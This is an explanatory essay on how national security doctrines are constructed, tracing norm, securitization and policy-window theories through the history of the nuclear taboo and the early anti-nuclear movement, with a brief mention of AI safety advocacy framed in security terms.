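# How National Security Doctrines Are Made: The Nuclear Taboo, the Anti-Nuclear Movement, the Iraq War and AI Safety

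## What does it mean to say that a security doctrine is constructed?

A security doctrine is a state's settled view of what threatens it and which responses it may or must make. Nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons, is one example. Officials usually present their doctrines as conclusions from facts about weapons and enemies, but those facts can be a poor guide to how doctrine will develop. In the 1950s, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and other senior American officials expected small nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons of war, as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald recounts in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), but this never happened.

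Scholars disagree about why. Some give much of the credit to the scientists, protesters and diplomats who argued that nuclear weapons were different. Others think the outcome would have been much the same without them. Scholars have a similar disagreement about the failed attempt after 1945 to put the bomb under international control, and about the neoconservatives' campaign to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The neoconservatives were a loose American intellectual movement that favoured US primacy and readiness to act alone. The disagreement is now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because some people who fear disaster from advanced AI have begun to make their case in national security terms.

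*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states or soldiers. Norms differ from other rules because they carry a sense of "ought". People who break a norm meet disapproval, and people who keep it earn praise or, once it has become second nature, no reaction. Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it. Slavery also rested on norms, because slaveholders and many others thought it proper. A taboo is an especially forceful norm, a prohibition that people associate with danger and with dreadful consequences if it is broken. The nuclear taboo is the shared belief that nobody may use nuclear weapons first. Tannenwald identifies the taboo with this belief rather than with behaviour, so the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 does not by itself show that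 a taboo exists.

A taboo is also not a doctrine. A doctrine sets out what one state or alliance will do about a range of dangers, while a taboo is shared by many states and rules out one kind of act, which limits what a doctrine may contain. As Tannenwald notes, the nuclear taboo does not forbid states to own nuclear weapons or to prepare openly to use them, and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five declared nuclear states do both until complete disarmament. The taboo has not become law either, and American legal analyses have repeatedly supported the defensive use of nuclear weapons. A government can therefore respect the taboo and still rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation for its defence. It would have much more trouble adopting a doctrine that lets commanders choose between nuclear and conventional shells based on cost and convenience.

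### Facts and their interpretation

Realists hold that states with no common government above them must rely on their own power, so they expect doctrine to follow the balance of power and the weapons available. They see the long record of nuclear restraint as prudence, or as a custom that suits the strongest states. Rationalists assume that actors choose the best means to given ends, and they readily accept norms that are useful. Because nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them, rationalists consider a convention against using them plainly sensible. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons serves as what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a place where opponents can agree to stop because it stands out to both of them. In both accounts, advocates play a small role because they may hasten the result, but power, interest and technology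 would have produced something like it anyway.

Constructivists reply that people must interpret facts before they can act on them, and that interests develop over time. A nuclear bomb's heat and blast are physical facts, but people had to decide whether to class the bomb with artillery or with poison gas, and after 1945 they could have chosen either. Tannenwald grants that the focal-point argument is partly true, but asks where the focal point came from. Somebody had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and others had to defend it when engineers blurred it by producing smaller, less destructive nuclear bombs. She adds that the United States opposed the creation of a taboo early in the nuclear era, when one was taking shape, which is especially awkward for realists.

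In practice most accounts mix the two, so the dispute is mostly about how much each matters. Finnemore and Sikkink describe "strategic social construction", in which people calculate rationally how to change what others want or consider proper. Both campaigners and governments do this. The Soviet Union regularly proposed a ban on the use of nuclear weapons while building its own, and American leaders saw the proposals as largely propaganda.

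To call a threat constructed is to make a claim about how it came to be seen as a threat, not about whether the danger exists. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) say that when security language succeeds, it shows that a portrayal was persuasive, not that the state's survival was truly at stake. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of research on how issues become security issues, opens with examples of a threat that didn't exist and one that does. George W. Bush convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction when he had none. Global warming is real, but states have reacted to it in very different ways.

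A danger can also exist for a long time before anybody treats it as one. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against smoking suddenly grew stronger when the effects of secondhand smoke on bystanders became widely known. The smoke had been harming bystanders all along. New evidence made the difference, but it did so by leading people to reinterpret a private habit as a harm to innocent people. Whether a threat is real and how it reached the agenda are separate questions, and answering one does little to answer the other.

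### Securitization

Three accounts of how advocacy works recur in the literature, and they differ in whom the advocate has to persuade. The first is securitization, in which an actor successfully presents an issue as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures. The concept comes from the Danish scholar Ole Wæver, who set it out in *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He borrows an idea from the philosophy of language, that some utterances do more than describe. Saying "I promise," for example, makes a promise. In Wæver's account, a representative of the state who calls a development a security problem likewise claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

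*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Wæver wrote with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, turned the idea into a method. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valued (the "referent object", most often the state), that the matter is urgent, and that normal procedure will be too slow or too weak. This declaration is a "securitizing move", which an audience can accept or reject. The issue becomes a security issue only if the audience accepts. It then leaves ordinary politics, where it had to compete with other goods for money and attention, and the government gains room for secrecy, emergency powers or force.

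The theory is weak in its account of the audience. In his earlier essay, Wæver wrote that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one, which leaves an audience nothing to decide. A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), rests on a shared understanding within a political community. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and it remains unclear whose assent counts. *‘Securitization’ revisited* cites research by Roe on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but Parliament's agreement was enough. McDonald (2008), in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, objects that the framework is too narrow because it concentrates on what dominant actors say and the moment when they say it. This objection matters a great deal for studying advocates, who seldom hold office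 and often work for decades before a minister repeats their argument.

Wæver also doubted that calling a problem a security issue always helps the people who seek that label. The label evokes threat and defence and gives the state a leading role, which he thought "is not always an improvement" for a problem such as environmental damage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, following work by Rhinard and colleagues, describe a milder form, in which officials speak of risks rather than threats. Officials who speak of threats point to an imminent danger, often an adversary, to justify exceptional measures, while those who speak of risks point to conditions that might lead to harm and ask for precaution, safety margins and better regulation.

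Macrosecuritization is securitization in which what needs protecting is humanity, or some other group larger than the nation. Buzan and Wæver developed the concept in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) to fill a gap in their own theory. They had argued that most securitization takes place between states and similar groups, because such groups easily come to see one another as threats. A speaker appealing on behalf of the whole world, by contrast, has trouble finding an audience. Securitization at the global and national levels can coexist, but the two can also conflict. For example, a government may agree that nuclear war endangers humanity and still conclude that it needs more warheads than its rival.

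### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a slower process with three stages. In the first, a norm emerges as norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who campaign for a new standard of conduct, try to persuade governments to adopt it. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders at the time regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that they could protect the wounded and still win. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation from which to campaign, and they rely on framing, which means choosing language that names a problem and dramatises it.

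Some norm entrepreneurs rely on expertise. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy goals, and whose knowledge governments depend on. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Peter Haas's study of the cleanup of the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Such experts can change policy from inside government without a mass movement.

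If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, which in empirical studies rarely comes before about a third of all states have joined. Some states matter more than others. Britain and France produced land mines, so their decision in 1997 to support a ban probably counted for more than the support of countries that had none. After the tipping point, the norm spreads in a cascade. Governments now follow because other governments praise or shame them, because they want to belong, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Women's suffrage spread much faster at this stage. Twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. In the last stage, the norm becomes so familiar that people stop debating it.

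The model describes the pattern better than it explains it. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that nobody has a theory of why some do or a way to predict when they will.

### Policy windows

Advocates sometimes succeed without persuading a broad public or a third of the world's governments. The political scientist John Kingdon showed how in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of why the US federal government took up some issues in health and transport and neglected others. He distinguished three largely separate streams: problems, proposals and politics. Officials learn of problems through statistics, accidents and complaints. Specialists circulate and redraft proposals long before anyone in power asks for them. Politics changes with elections, new administrations and shifts in public mood.

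A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change makes it possible to adopt a policy that opponents could block before. Policy entrepreneurs promote a ready-made policy and wait for such a moment, or try to create one. When it comes, they present their proposal as the answer to the new problem to officials who now have a reason to act. Attention soon moves on and the window closes. A shock can make some change likely without determining which change, and a proposal that is already written has an advantage even over a better idea that nobody has worked out. *‘Securitization’ revisited* describes an attempt by Léonard and Kaunert to combine Kingdon's streams with securitization theory, to distinguish the different audiences and trace how each affects the eventual policy.

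### How to tell whether advocates mattered

All three accounts make it easy to find an advocate behind any policy, since nearly every policy had some. Stronger evidence is a change in policy while the material facts stayed the same. Iraq is an obvious comparison, because what Washington knew of its weapons changed much less between 1998 and 2002 than American policy did. However, the facts never stay entirely the same, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 fell between those two dates. Policy also changes by degrees, and *‘Securitization’ revisited* raises this as a difficulty with treating policy change as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat. Even when policy changes and the facts do not, the cause could be a shock or a new president as easily as a campaign.

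Private records help to identify what caused a decision. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms leave evidence because people feel obliged to justify themselves. The United States would not have explained why it needed land mines in Korea if it had not recognised a growing norm against them. But public explanations are meant for an audience, so a leader may profess a scruple he does not feel, or blame public opinion for a decision he made for other reasons. Minutes, diaries and memoranda for colleagues are better evidence of whether leaders were responding to advocates, especially when an official complains about the pressure. Silence in these records is harder to interpret. It may mean that nobody in the room cared about the advocates, or that their norm was so well established that nobody thought of proposing the forbidden option.

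No document can settle whether the result would have come about without the people who campaigned for it, but historians can test rival explanations by checking whether the timing fits. Tannenwald argues against the view that the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers produced the taboo, because the stalemate became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to emerge. Campaigners may also be necessary early in a campaign but not later. According to the research on suffrage that Finnemore and Sikkink cite, no country gave women the vote before 1930 without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure.

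Another difficulty is that scholars mostly study campaigns that succeeded, because those leave a treaty or a taboo to explain. Any feature the successes share, such as committed leaders, striking images or good organisation, can then look like a cause, although it may have been just as common among campaigns that nobody remembers. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also organised a powerful temperance movement, which never reached a tipping point. Drawing on work by Margaret Keck and Sikkink, they explain the failure by arguing that norms about legal equality and bodily harm to innocent people spread more easily between cultures. That may well be right, but they fitted the explanation to results they already knew. Richard Price, who studied the prohibition of chemical weapons, rejects this kind of argument, saying that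 those weapons are no more terrible than others that states have not singled out.

Failures within a single case allow a fairer comparison, because the period, the opponents and often the people are the same. The scientists who wanted international control of the bomb did not get it, and the movement against nuclear weapons did not abolish them. The Eisenhower administration had far greater means than any protest group, but it could not get small nuclear weapons accepted as ordinary weapons. Those who credit the taboo to persistent advocacy have to explain why the first two efforts failed, and those who credit it to the interests of the powerful have to explain the third failure.

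## How did the taboo on using nuclear weapons form?

Shortly after the Second World War, about 86 percent of Americans surveyed approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Only pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists protested early on. When President Richard Nixon talked to his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, in 1972 about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, both men knew it was a bluff. By then, the United States had built an immense arsenal and fought two long wars against opponents who had no nuclear weapons of their own.

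Deterrence, the usual explanation for restraint, does not easily explain those wars. Tannenwald called it "either wrong or incomplete" in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), an article on American decisions. In the preface to her 2007 book of the same title, she recalls that as a student she belonged to the movement to freeze the nuclear arms race, and later found that deterrence theory could not explain why a nuclear state would not use its nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none.

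She traces four pathways by which the taboo developed. The first is societal pressure from below, in which protest groups and international organisations make an issue political and push governments to change. In the second, which she calls normative power politics, a state tries to discredit a weapon because it favours a rival, and the rival defends it. Third, individual leaders may hold back out of conscience or because they doubt that the weapons have any military use. Fourth, repeated non-use can become an obligation, as custom does in international law. A state may refrain for any reason, even a shortage of bombs, but after enough years other states come to expect restraint and then demand it.

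Tannenwald thinks the pathways worked together and does not estimate how much each contributed. This makes her account hard to refute, though the order of events helps somewhat in judging it.

### Two precedents from the war

In 1945 nobody had settled what kind of weapon the atomic bomb was, and the war had left two models for how to treat it. One was strategic bombing. The firebombing of Tokyo on 10 March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, while the atomic bomb immediately killed an estimated 70,000 to 80,000 in Hiroshima. American air commanders saw the bomb as a more efficient way to bomb cities, as they were already doing. One of their studies concluded in October 1945 that it had given them an additional weapon without altering their basic concept of an air offensive, and their early war plans called for dropping it on enemy cities.

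The other model was poison gas, which the main powers had used in the First World War but did not use on the battlefields of Europe in the Second. President Franklin Roosevelt publicly denounced it in 1943 as "terrible and inhumane". The Franck report, written by a group of atomic scientists in June 1945, suggested that public opinion might come to rule out the atomic bomb in the same way.

American officials soon began to fear exactly that. Reports of deaths from radiation reached them from Japan in the autumn, and radiation sounded much like poison. The War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, kept trying to play down the evidence. In a draft of September 1946, Harvey Bundy, a former assistant to the wartime secretary of war, wrote that the military would drop the bomb from a height that minimised radioactive poisoning, so that nobody could accuse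 it of using gas. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks this was probably untrue, because planners before Hiroshima gave little thought to radioactivity and chose the height mainly for the blast. Even if he is right, the draft shows what officials were worried about a year after Hiroshima.

### A category of its own

Harry Truman did more than any other official to set the bomb apart from other weapons, although he had ordered its use. On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, he halted further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he refused to give the armed forces custody of the weapons and placed them with a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. He later said that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women and children, and that the government had to treat it differently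 from rifles and cannon.

The armed forces could still obtain nuclear weapons under civilian custody. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) notes that the Atomic Energy Act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to them. But officers needed a presidential decision to get one, which they did not need for any other munition. Truman's record was also mixed. He began an enormous build-up of nuclear arms and put them at the centre of American strategy. He recoiled from using them during the Korean War, yet his government used the threat of them in diplomacy.

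The United Nations made the separation international. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose how states could eliminate atomic weapons "and all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". The wording came from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, who later said he had been thinking mainly of biological weapons. In August 1948 the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments excluded weapons of mass destruction from its work, defining them as atomic explosives, radioactive materials, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effects.

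The definition put the bomb in the same class as poison gas, which Groves had tried to prevent. It is hard to credit protesters or small countries with this, because the phrase began in an American draft and the great powers adopted it. Tannenwald argues that once the category existed, the UN gave governments without nuclear weapons a permanent forum for invoking it, which they did for decades despite American opposition.

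The Soviet Union also regularly proposed banning nuclear weapons. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm appeal to ban them, which Tannenwald says 500 million people signed. The Soviet Union had a clear motive, because its forces relied on numbers while the Western allies relied on the bomb. Tannenwald argues that the propaganda worked partly because many non-communists already agreed with it. The propaganda also meant that neither superpower could risk looking indifferent to disarmament, so both kept attending talks that neither took very seriously, and the talks kept the bomb's special status in public view.

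### Korea, 1953

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, when both the Korean War and the armistice talks were deadlocked. His discussions that year with the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign and defence officials, are the best early evidence of what American leaders thought was stopping them from using nuclear weapons.

On 11 February General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a zone of about 28 square miles around the town of Kaesong that both sides had agreed to leave alone during the talks. The American commander in the field reported that it was now full of enemy troops and supplies. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), Eisenhower suggested considering tactical atomic weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, since Kaesong offered a good target. Bradley thought it unwise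 to raise the idea with allies yet. Dulles spoke of "the moral problem" and of Soviet success in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and said the United States should try to break down this "false distinction". Eisenhower remarked that allies who objected might be asked to send three or more divisions instead, but then ruled out discussing weapons with them at all.

The military case for using atomic weapons in Korea was doubtful. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records that General Collins, speaking for the Army at a meeting that spring, said he was "very skeptical". The Communists had dug in along a 150-mile front, and tests the week before had shown that men in good shelters could be very close to an atomic explosion without being hurt. Eisenhower conceded on 31 March that there were few good tactical targets. He still thought using atomic weapons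 would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory and moved the front north to the narrow waist of the peninsula. He later wondered whether it might also be cheaper than shipping conventional ammunition across the Pacific.

Any big offensive also risked widening the war. In April the National Security Council's planning staff laid out the choices in *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953). When the council discussed the paper, Bradley explained that the course the Joint Chiefs preferred would mean carrying the war beyond Korea.

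The allies were a separate difficulty. The National Security Council's minutes for 31 March 1953 record that Deane Malott, one of several civilians whom the council had invited as consultants, argued for using "a couple of atomic weapons". Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious, because the allies expected to be the battleground in any atomic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The allies feared for their own survival, and that fear would have mattered to American officials even if nobody had thought the bomb immoral.

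In these minutes, Eisenhower and Dulles discussed other people's moral objections but voiced none of their own. They were "in complete agreement" that the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given the state of world opinion at the time. He was speaking in a secret meeting and had no reason to invent this obstacle.

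American leaders counted the taboo as a reason against using nuclear weapons, but the minutes do not show that it decided the matter. In late March 1953 Dulles already thought an armistice was within reach, and the two sides signed one in July, before anybody had to make a final choice. The inhibition also had limits. That autumn Eisenhower reminded the National Security Council that they had agreed to use atomic bombs if the Communists broke the armistice, and asked whether the allies understood this. Tannenwald claims only that the emerging taboo appears to have helped prevent a casual resort to nuclear weapons in these years.

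The dates also suggest that protesters were not responsible for this early stage. Mass protest against the bomb began in 1954, after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. By then, Eisenhower and Dulles had been complaining for a year about a taboo, which Dulles blamed on the Soviet Union. The UN's disarmament debates, Truman's example and the fears of European allies also came before the marches. If Tannenwald is right about societal pressure, it must have strengthened a taboo that others had started.

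### The campaign to make nuclear weapons ordinary

The administration responded by trying to have small nuclear weapons treated like any other weapon, an effort historians call conventionalization. The State Department had written in April 1953 of a need to "reduce the moral stigma". The Joint Chiefs worried that Korea had set a precedent of non-use, and they wanted to know whether they could count on the weapons next time. Both concerns fit Tannenwald's fourth pathway fairly well, since the generals expected a habit of restraint to become binding.

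The cost of the Cold War made it urgent for the Eisenhower administration to decide whether it would use nuclear weapons. On 7 October 1953 the National Security Council argued for hours about how to pay for a contest with the Soviet Union that might last for decades. George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, said that the country could bear heavy military spending for five years but not for twenty, and nuclear weapons seemed to offer more firepower for less money. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, asked whether the government intended to use the weapons it was spending so much on. According to the council's minutes, Eisenhower told the Joint Chiefs to plan on using nuclear weapons in a general war but not in "minor affairs". He wanted officials to persuade the allies before Washington announced anything, because he thought no other announcement would upset the world more. Dulles then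 repeated what the note-taker called his "often-expressed view" that they must somehow remove the taboo.

The National Security Council adopted the new policy, NSC 162/2, on 29 October 1953. Paragraph 39b said that in the event of hostilities the United States would regard nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The State and Defense departments soon disagreed about what this meant, according to *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (Smith, 1953). In December Dulles took suggestions for "normalizing" the use of atomic weapons to a conference with the British and French in Bermuda, and reported on their attitude to the National Security Council. A few weeks later he told the Council that his department was worried a proposed instruction might let the commander in the Far East use atomic weapons without asking Washington. No one had that worry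 about artillery, so the State Department was still treating atomic weapons as different even while it tried to get them accepted abroad as ordinary.

Military planners went furthest in treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones. In December 1954 NATO formally accepted that it might use tactical nuclear weapons first against a conventional Soviet attack, and allowed its commanders to plan on using them promptly. The United States moved large numbers of these weapons to Europe.

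Dulles meanwhile argued the case in public. At a press conference in December 1954, with China threatening the islands of Quemoy and Matsu in the Taiwan Strait, he said that American policy would gradually come to include atomic weapons "as conventional weapons for tactical purposes". He compared them with the ordinary bombs that had destroyed German cities and said atomic weapons were merely more destructive. In the journal *Foreign Affairs* in October 1957, he claimed that new designs could largely confine blast and radiation to chosen targets. If that was true, small nuclear weapons no longer belonged with poison gas under the UN definition. The government also formally stated for the first time that using nuclear weapons was lawful, in the Army's manual on the laws of war.

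Tannenwald accepts that all this was partly meant to deter Moscow and Beijing, since a threat works better if the weapon seems usable, but she also points to documents that no adversary was meant to see. A 1955 intelligence estimate warned of growing public pressure on governments to ensure that nobody used nuclear weapons in war. In both the Taiwan Strait crisis and the 1954 crisis over the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, Eisenhower and Dulles treated hostile opinion as an unwelcome limit on their freedom. The United States used no nuclear weapons in either crisis, which strengthened the precedent that had troubled the Joint Chiefs after Korea.

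By 1957 the administration was divided over how much to rely on nuclear weapons. A draft policy that came before the National Security Council on 27 May would have the United States rely mainly on nuclear weapons and consider them "as conventional weapons from a military point of view". It also dropped the existing rule that American forces must not become so dependent on tactical nuclear weapons that they could not intervene in a local war without using them. According to the council's minutes (National Security Council, 1957), the State Department objected that the president had to stay free to choose his weapons, that allies might withdraw their bases, and that the change could damage American "moral leadership" by seeming to commit the country to undue force.

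At the same meeting Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready to accept the general use of nuclear weapons in local conflicts. If the United States used them, he said, others would see it as a ruthless military power, as they had seen Germany. He mentioned that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, had deep religious objections to such weapons. Dulles still expected the public to accept their use eventually, and he did not say that his own view had changed. In 1958 Eisenhower told him that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed their course. That August, when advisers brought Eisenhower enthusiastic reports of new weapons tests, he replied that thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful but not as powerful as world opinion.

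In July 1959, State Department officials were still trying to have the sentence about conventional weapons removed from planning documents, and the administration had not settled the argument when Eisenhower left office in January 1961. Conventionalization had succeeded only in part. The weapons were in Europe, with plans and commanders ready to use them, but most people still refused to think of them as ordinary.

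That refusal is hard to explain if the line between nuclear and conventional weapons arose on its own, since the most powerful government in the world spent about five years trying to erase it. A rationalist can answer that fear of escalation would have defeated the campaign anyway, because both superpowers now had hydrogen bombs and a small nuclear strike might lead to a large one. Tannenwald agrees that such fear helped the taboo. But according to the 1957 draft, limited use was unlikely by itself to bring general nuclear war, so some of the government's own planners did not find the danger decisive. In the discussions she quotes, Eisenhower and Dulles blamed the setback mainly on public opinion.

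### From inhibition to institutions

In Tannenwald's account, a second stage began with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. Leaders on both sides concluded that such a war would be a disaster for both, and they began to write restraint into agreements and procedures. She accepts that self-interest explains much of the restraint from this point on.

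Part of the change was in who held office. John F. Kennedy's administration built up conventional forces to give a president other options in a crisis. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, both regarded using nuclear weapons as largely unthinkable, for moral and political reasons as well as military ones. They blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and had electronic locks fitted to prevent unauthorised launches. Both men let it be known that they would not recommend first use to a president, although NATO's strategy rested on the threat of it. Rusk later wrote that Americans "would have worn the mark of Cain" for generations. His memoir is weaker evidence than the minutes from the 1950s, because by the time he published it, few readers would have admired a different view. The locks are better evidence, because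 they cost money and made the weapons slower to use.

The Vietnam War tested this restraint against an enemy without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argues that the war confirmed that using even tactical nuclear weapons there would be a political disaster, and she cites a study that four scientists wrote for the Army in 1967. Her most telling case is Nixon and Kissinger. She concludes from White House tapes and papers from the spring of 1972 that neither man necessarily shared the taboo, but both knew that other people's belief in it constrained them. Eisenhower and Dulles had been in much the same position in 1953, but they had expected to change people's minds, and Nixon had no comparable programme. Whether Nixon also held back because he feared the Soviet Union and China is part of the dispute over prudence.

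International pressure against using nuclear weapons grew as former colonies joined the UN. From 1961, states outside both Cold War blocs had the votes to pass General Assembly resolutions calling the use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity. The United States opposed these resolutions but made concessions on narrower points.

In 1967 Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, where member states agree not to make, acquire or station nuclear weapons. The United States signed the protocol that barred it from using nuclear weapons against members of the zone in 1968 and ratified it in 1971. Tannenwald describes this as the first legal limit that Washington accepted on its right to use nuclear weapons, though she dates it to 1967. In 1978 the United States and other nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons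 against states that had none and had joined the Nonproliferation Treaty. These promises, which diplomats call negative security assurances, were political statements and were not legally binding.

Internal papers suggest why Washington agreed. In 1966, American arms control officials argued that an assurance would encourage more states to join the Nonproliferation Treaty, then under negotiation, and would help to fend off "disadvantageous limitations", meaning a general promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States gave up an option it had little wish to use so that it could keep the option of first use in Europe, which it thought it needed. Realists would recognise this kind of bargaining. But the officials were bargaining because other governments kept pressing them, and each promise meant that a later president would have more to explain if he broke it.

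Tannenwald may overstate the significance of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. She argues that it was in effect an agreement not to strike first with strategic weapons, because each side left itself open to retaliation. But the treaty did not restrict the use of any nuclear weapon, and a government that cared only about its own survival could have signed it.

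The taboo is easier to see where officials gave up nuclear devices that were hard to fault on narrower grounds. The Atomic Energy Commission had hoped to use nuclear explosions for peaceful work such as large excavations, but the United States dropped the programme in the 1970s. There were objections about cost, feasibility and the environment, but Schelling thought the decisive argument was that such explosions would get the world used to nuclear blasts. The neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to release more radiation and less blast and heat, met a similar objection in 1977 and 1978. It was arguably preferable, under the traditional ethics of war, to the huge warheads already in the arsenal. Opponents objected that it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable, and President Jimmy Carter put off building it. Dulles had argued that people should accept nuclear weapons precisely because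 their explosions could be made smaller and more controllable.

First use nevertheless remained NATO's official strategy, and the United States still refused to renounce it. By the late 1970s American leaders could defend first use as a last resort against a Soviet invasion of Europe, but no longer easily in the kind of local war that Eisenhower's government had planned for.

### Chance

Some of this might easily have gone differently. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, at first because they were difficult to build, and Tannenwald thinks this gave the taboo time to take root before it had to restrain many governments. She also suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all. In 1946, a president who thought as Eisenhower did in 1953 could have handed the bombs to the armed forces when most of the public approved of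 the bombing of Hiroshima and no other country could retaliate. By the time Eisenhower tried to have nuclear weapons treated like any others, he had to overcome eight years of precedent and the objections of frightened allies.

Her suggestion weakens the case that societal pressure created the taboo. If reversing the order of the two presidents could have prevented the taboo, the later protests were not bound to produce it. Her suggestion weakens at least as much the view that the taboo followed from the weapons themselves, because they would have been just as destructive whichever president took office first.

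## What did the anti-nuclear movement change, and what did it not?

Mass protest came in two waves, one from 1954 to 1963 against nuclear tests and another in the first half of the 1980s against the arms race and new missiles. It began too late to have started the taboo on using nuclear weapons, but its admirers credit it with the pause in nuclear testing in 1958, the partial test ban of 1963, President Carter's decision in 1978 to put off the neutron bomb, and the treaty of 1987 that rid Europe of a whole class of missiles. Many of the movement's leaders wanted to abolish nuclear weapons altogether, but they failed to do so.

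### The Soviet connection

Few people demonstrated against the bomb in the 1940s. Tannenwald dates the first rally that openly demanded its abolition to October 1949, when citizens of Hiroshima defied the American occupation's rules to gather. The communist-led Stockholm appeal of 1950 reached far more people. Many who signed it presumably cared more about the bomb than about Soviet policy, but the appeal let Western governments answer their critics, long afterward, by saying that people who wanted to ban the bomb were helping Moscow.

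Later groups faced this charge even when they tried to stay independent of both governments. Pugwash, founded in 1957 by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, brought together scientists from both blocs, usually without publicity. Its harshest American critics called it a communist front, while Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism (Evangelista, Clavarino et al., 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). In 1961, a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff study of its conferences.

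The suspicion had some basis. Some scientists in the network belonged to the World Peace Council, the body behind the Stockholm appeal, and China's government controlled the Chinese delegation, although everyone was supposed to speak as an individual. American delegates also kept in close touch with the White House at times, partly because this made foreign colleagues take them more seriously. Some access to power made the scientists more useful as a channel between two hostile governments, but it also made their independence harder to prove.

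### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Marshall Islands, a UN trust territory in the Pacific. Fallout, the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, spread beyond a danger zone of 50,000 square miles, roughly the area of New England. Marshall Islanders had to leave their homes, and many later developed cancer and other illnesses linked to radiation. Radioactive ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, sickening the crew and eventually killing one of them.

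Fallout also reached people who lived nowhere near a test site. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer and genetic defects, in animal bones and milk products. Testing therefore mattered to parents who bought milk, even if they took no interest in nuclear strategy. By late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out at least 190 tests, most of them in the atmosphere.

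Tannenwald considers this change of perception one of the movement's main accomplishments. People had thought of nuclear weapons mostly as very large explosives, but began to see them as closer to chemical or biological weapons. The weapons now seemed dangerous even without a war. In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, broadcast a "Declaration of Conscience" warning that more radioactivity from atomic bombs would be a catastrophe for the human race.

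Other campaigners made a moral case that, unlike Schweitzer's objection, did not depend on fallout. In February 1958 Canon John Collins, a leader of Britain's new Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), told a meeting of 5,000 people that whether to arm with nuclear weapons was perhaps "the supreme moral issue of our day". In the United States, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) ran a newspaper advertisement calling for "a higher loyalty" to the human community than to the nation. This appeal was an early attempt at what scholars later called macrosecuritization.

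The movement also told the public things that governments would not. According to Tannenwald, the United States and other Western governments suppressed information about radiation hazards and spread pro-nuclear propaganda, some of which they knew to be false. They also monitored peace groups and tried to derail meetings, including those of Pugwash. Scientists outside government therefore mattered as an alternative source of facts, regardless of how many people marched.

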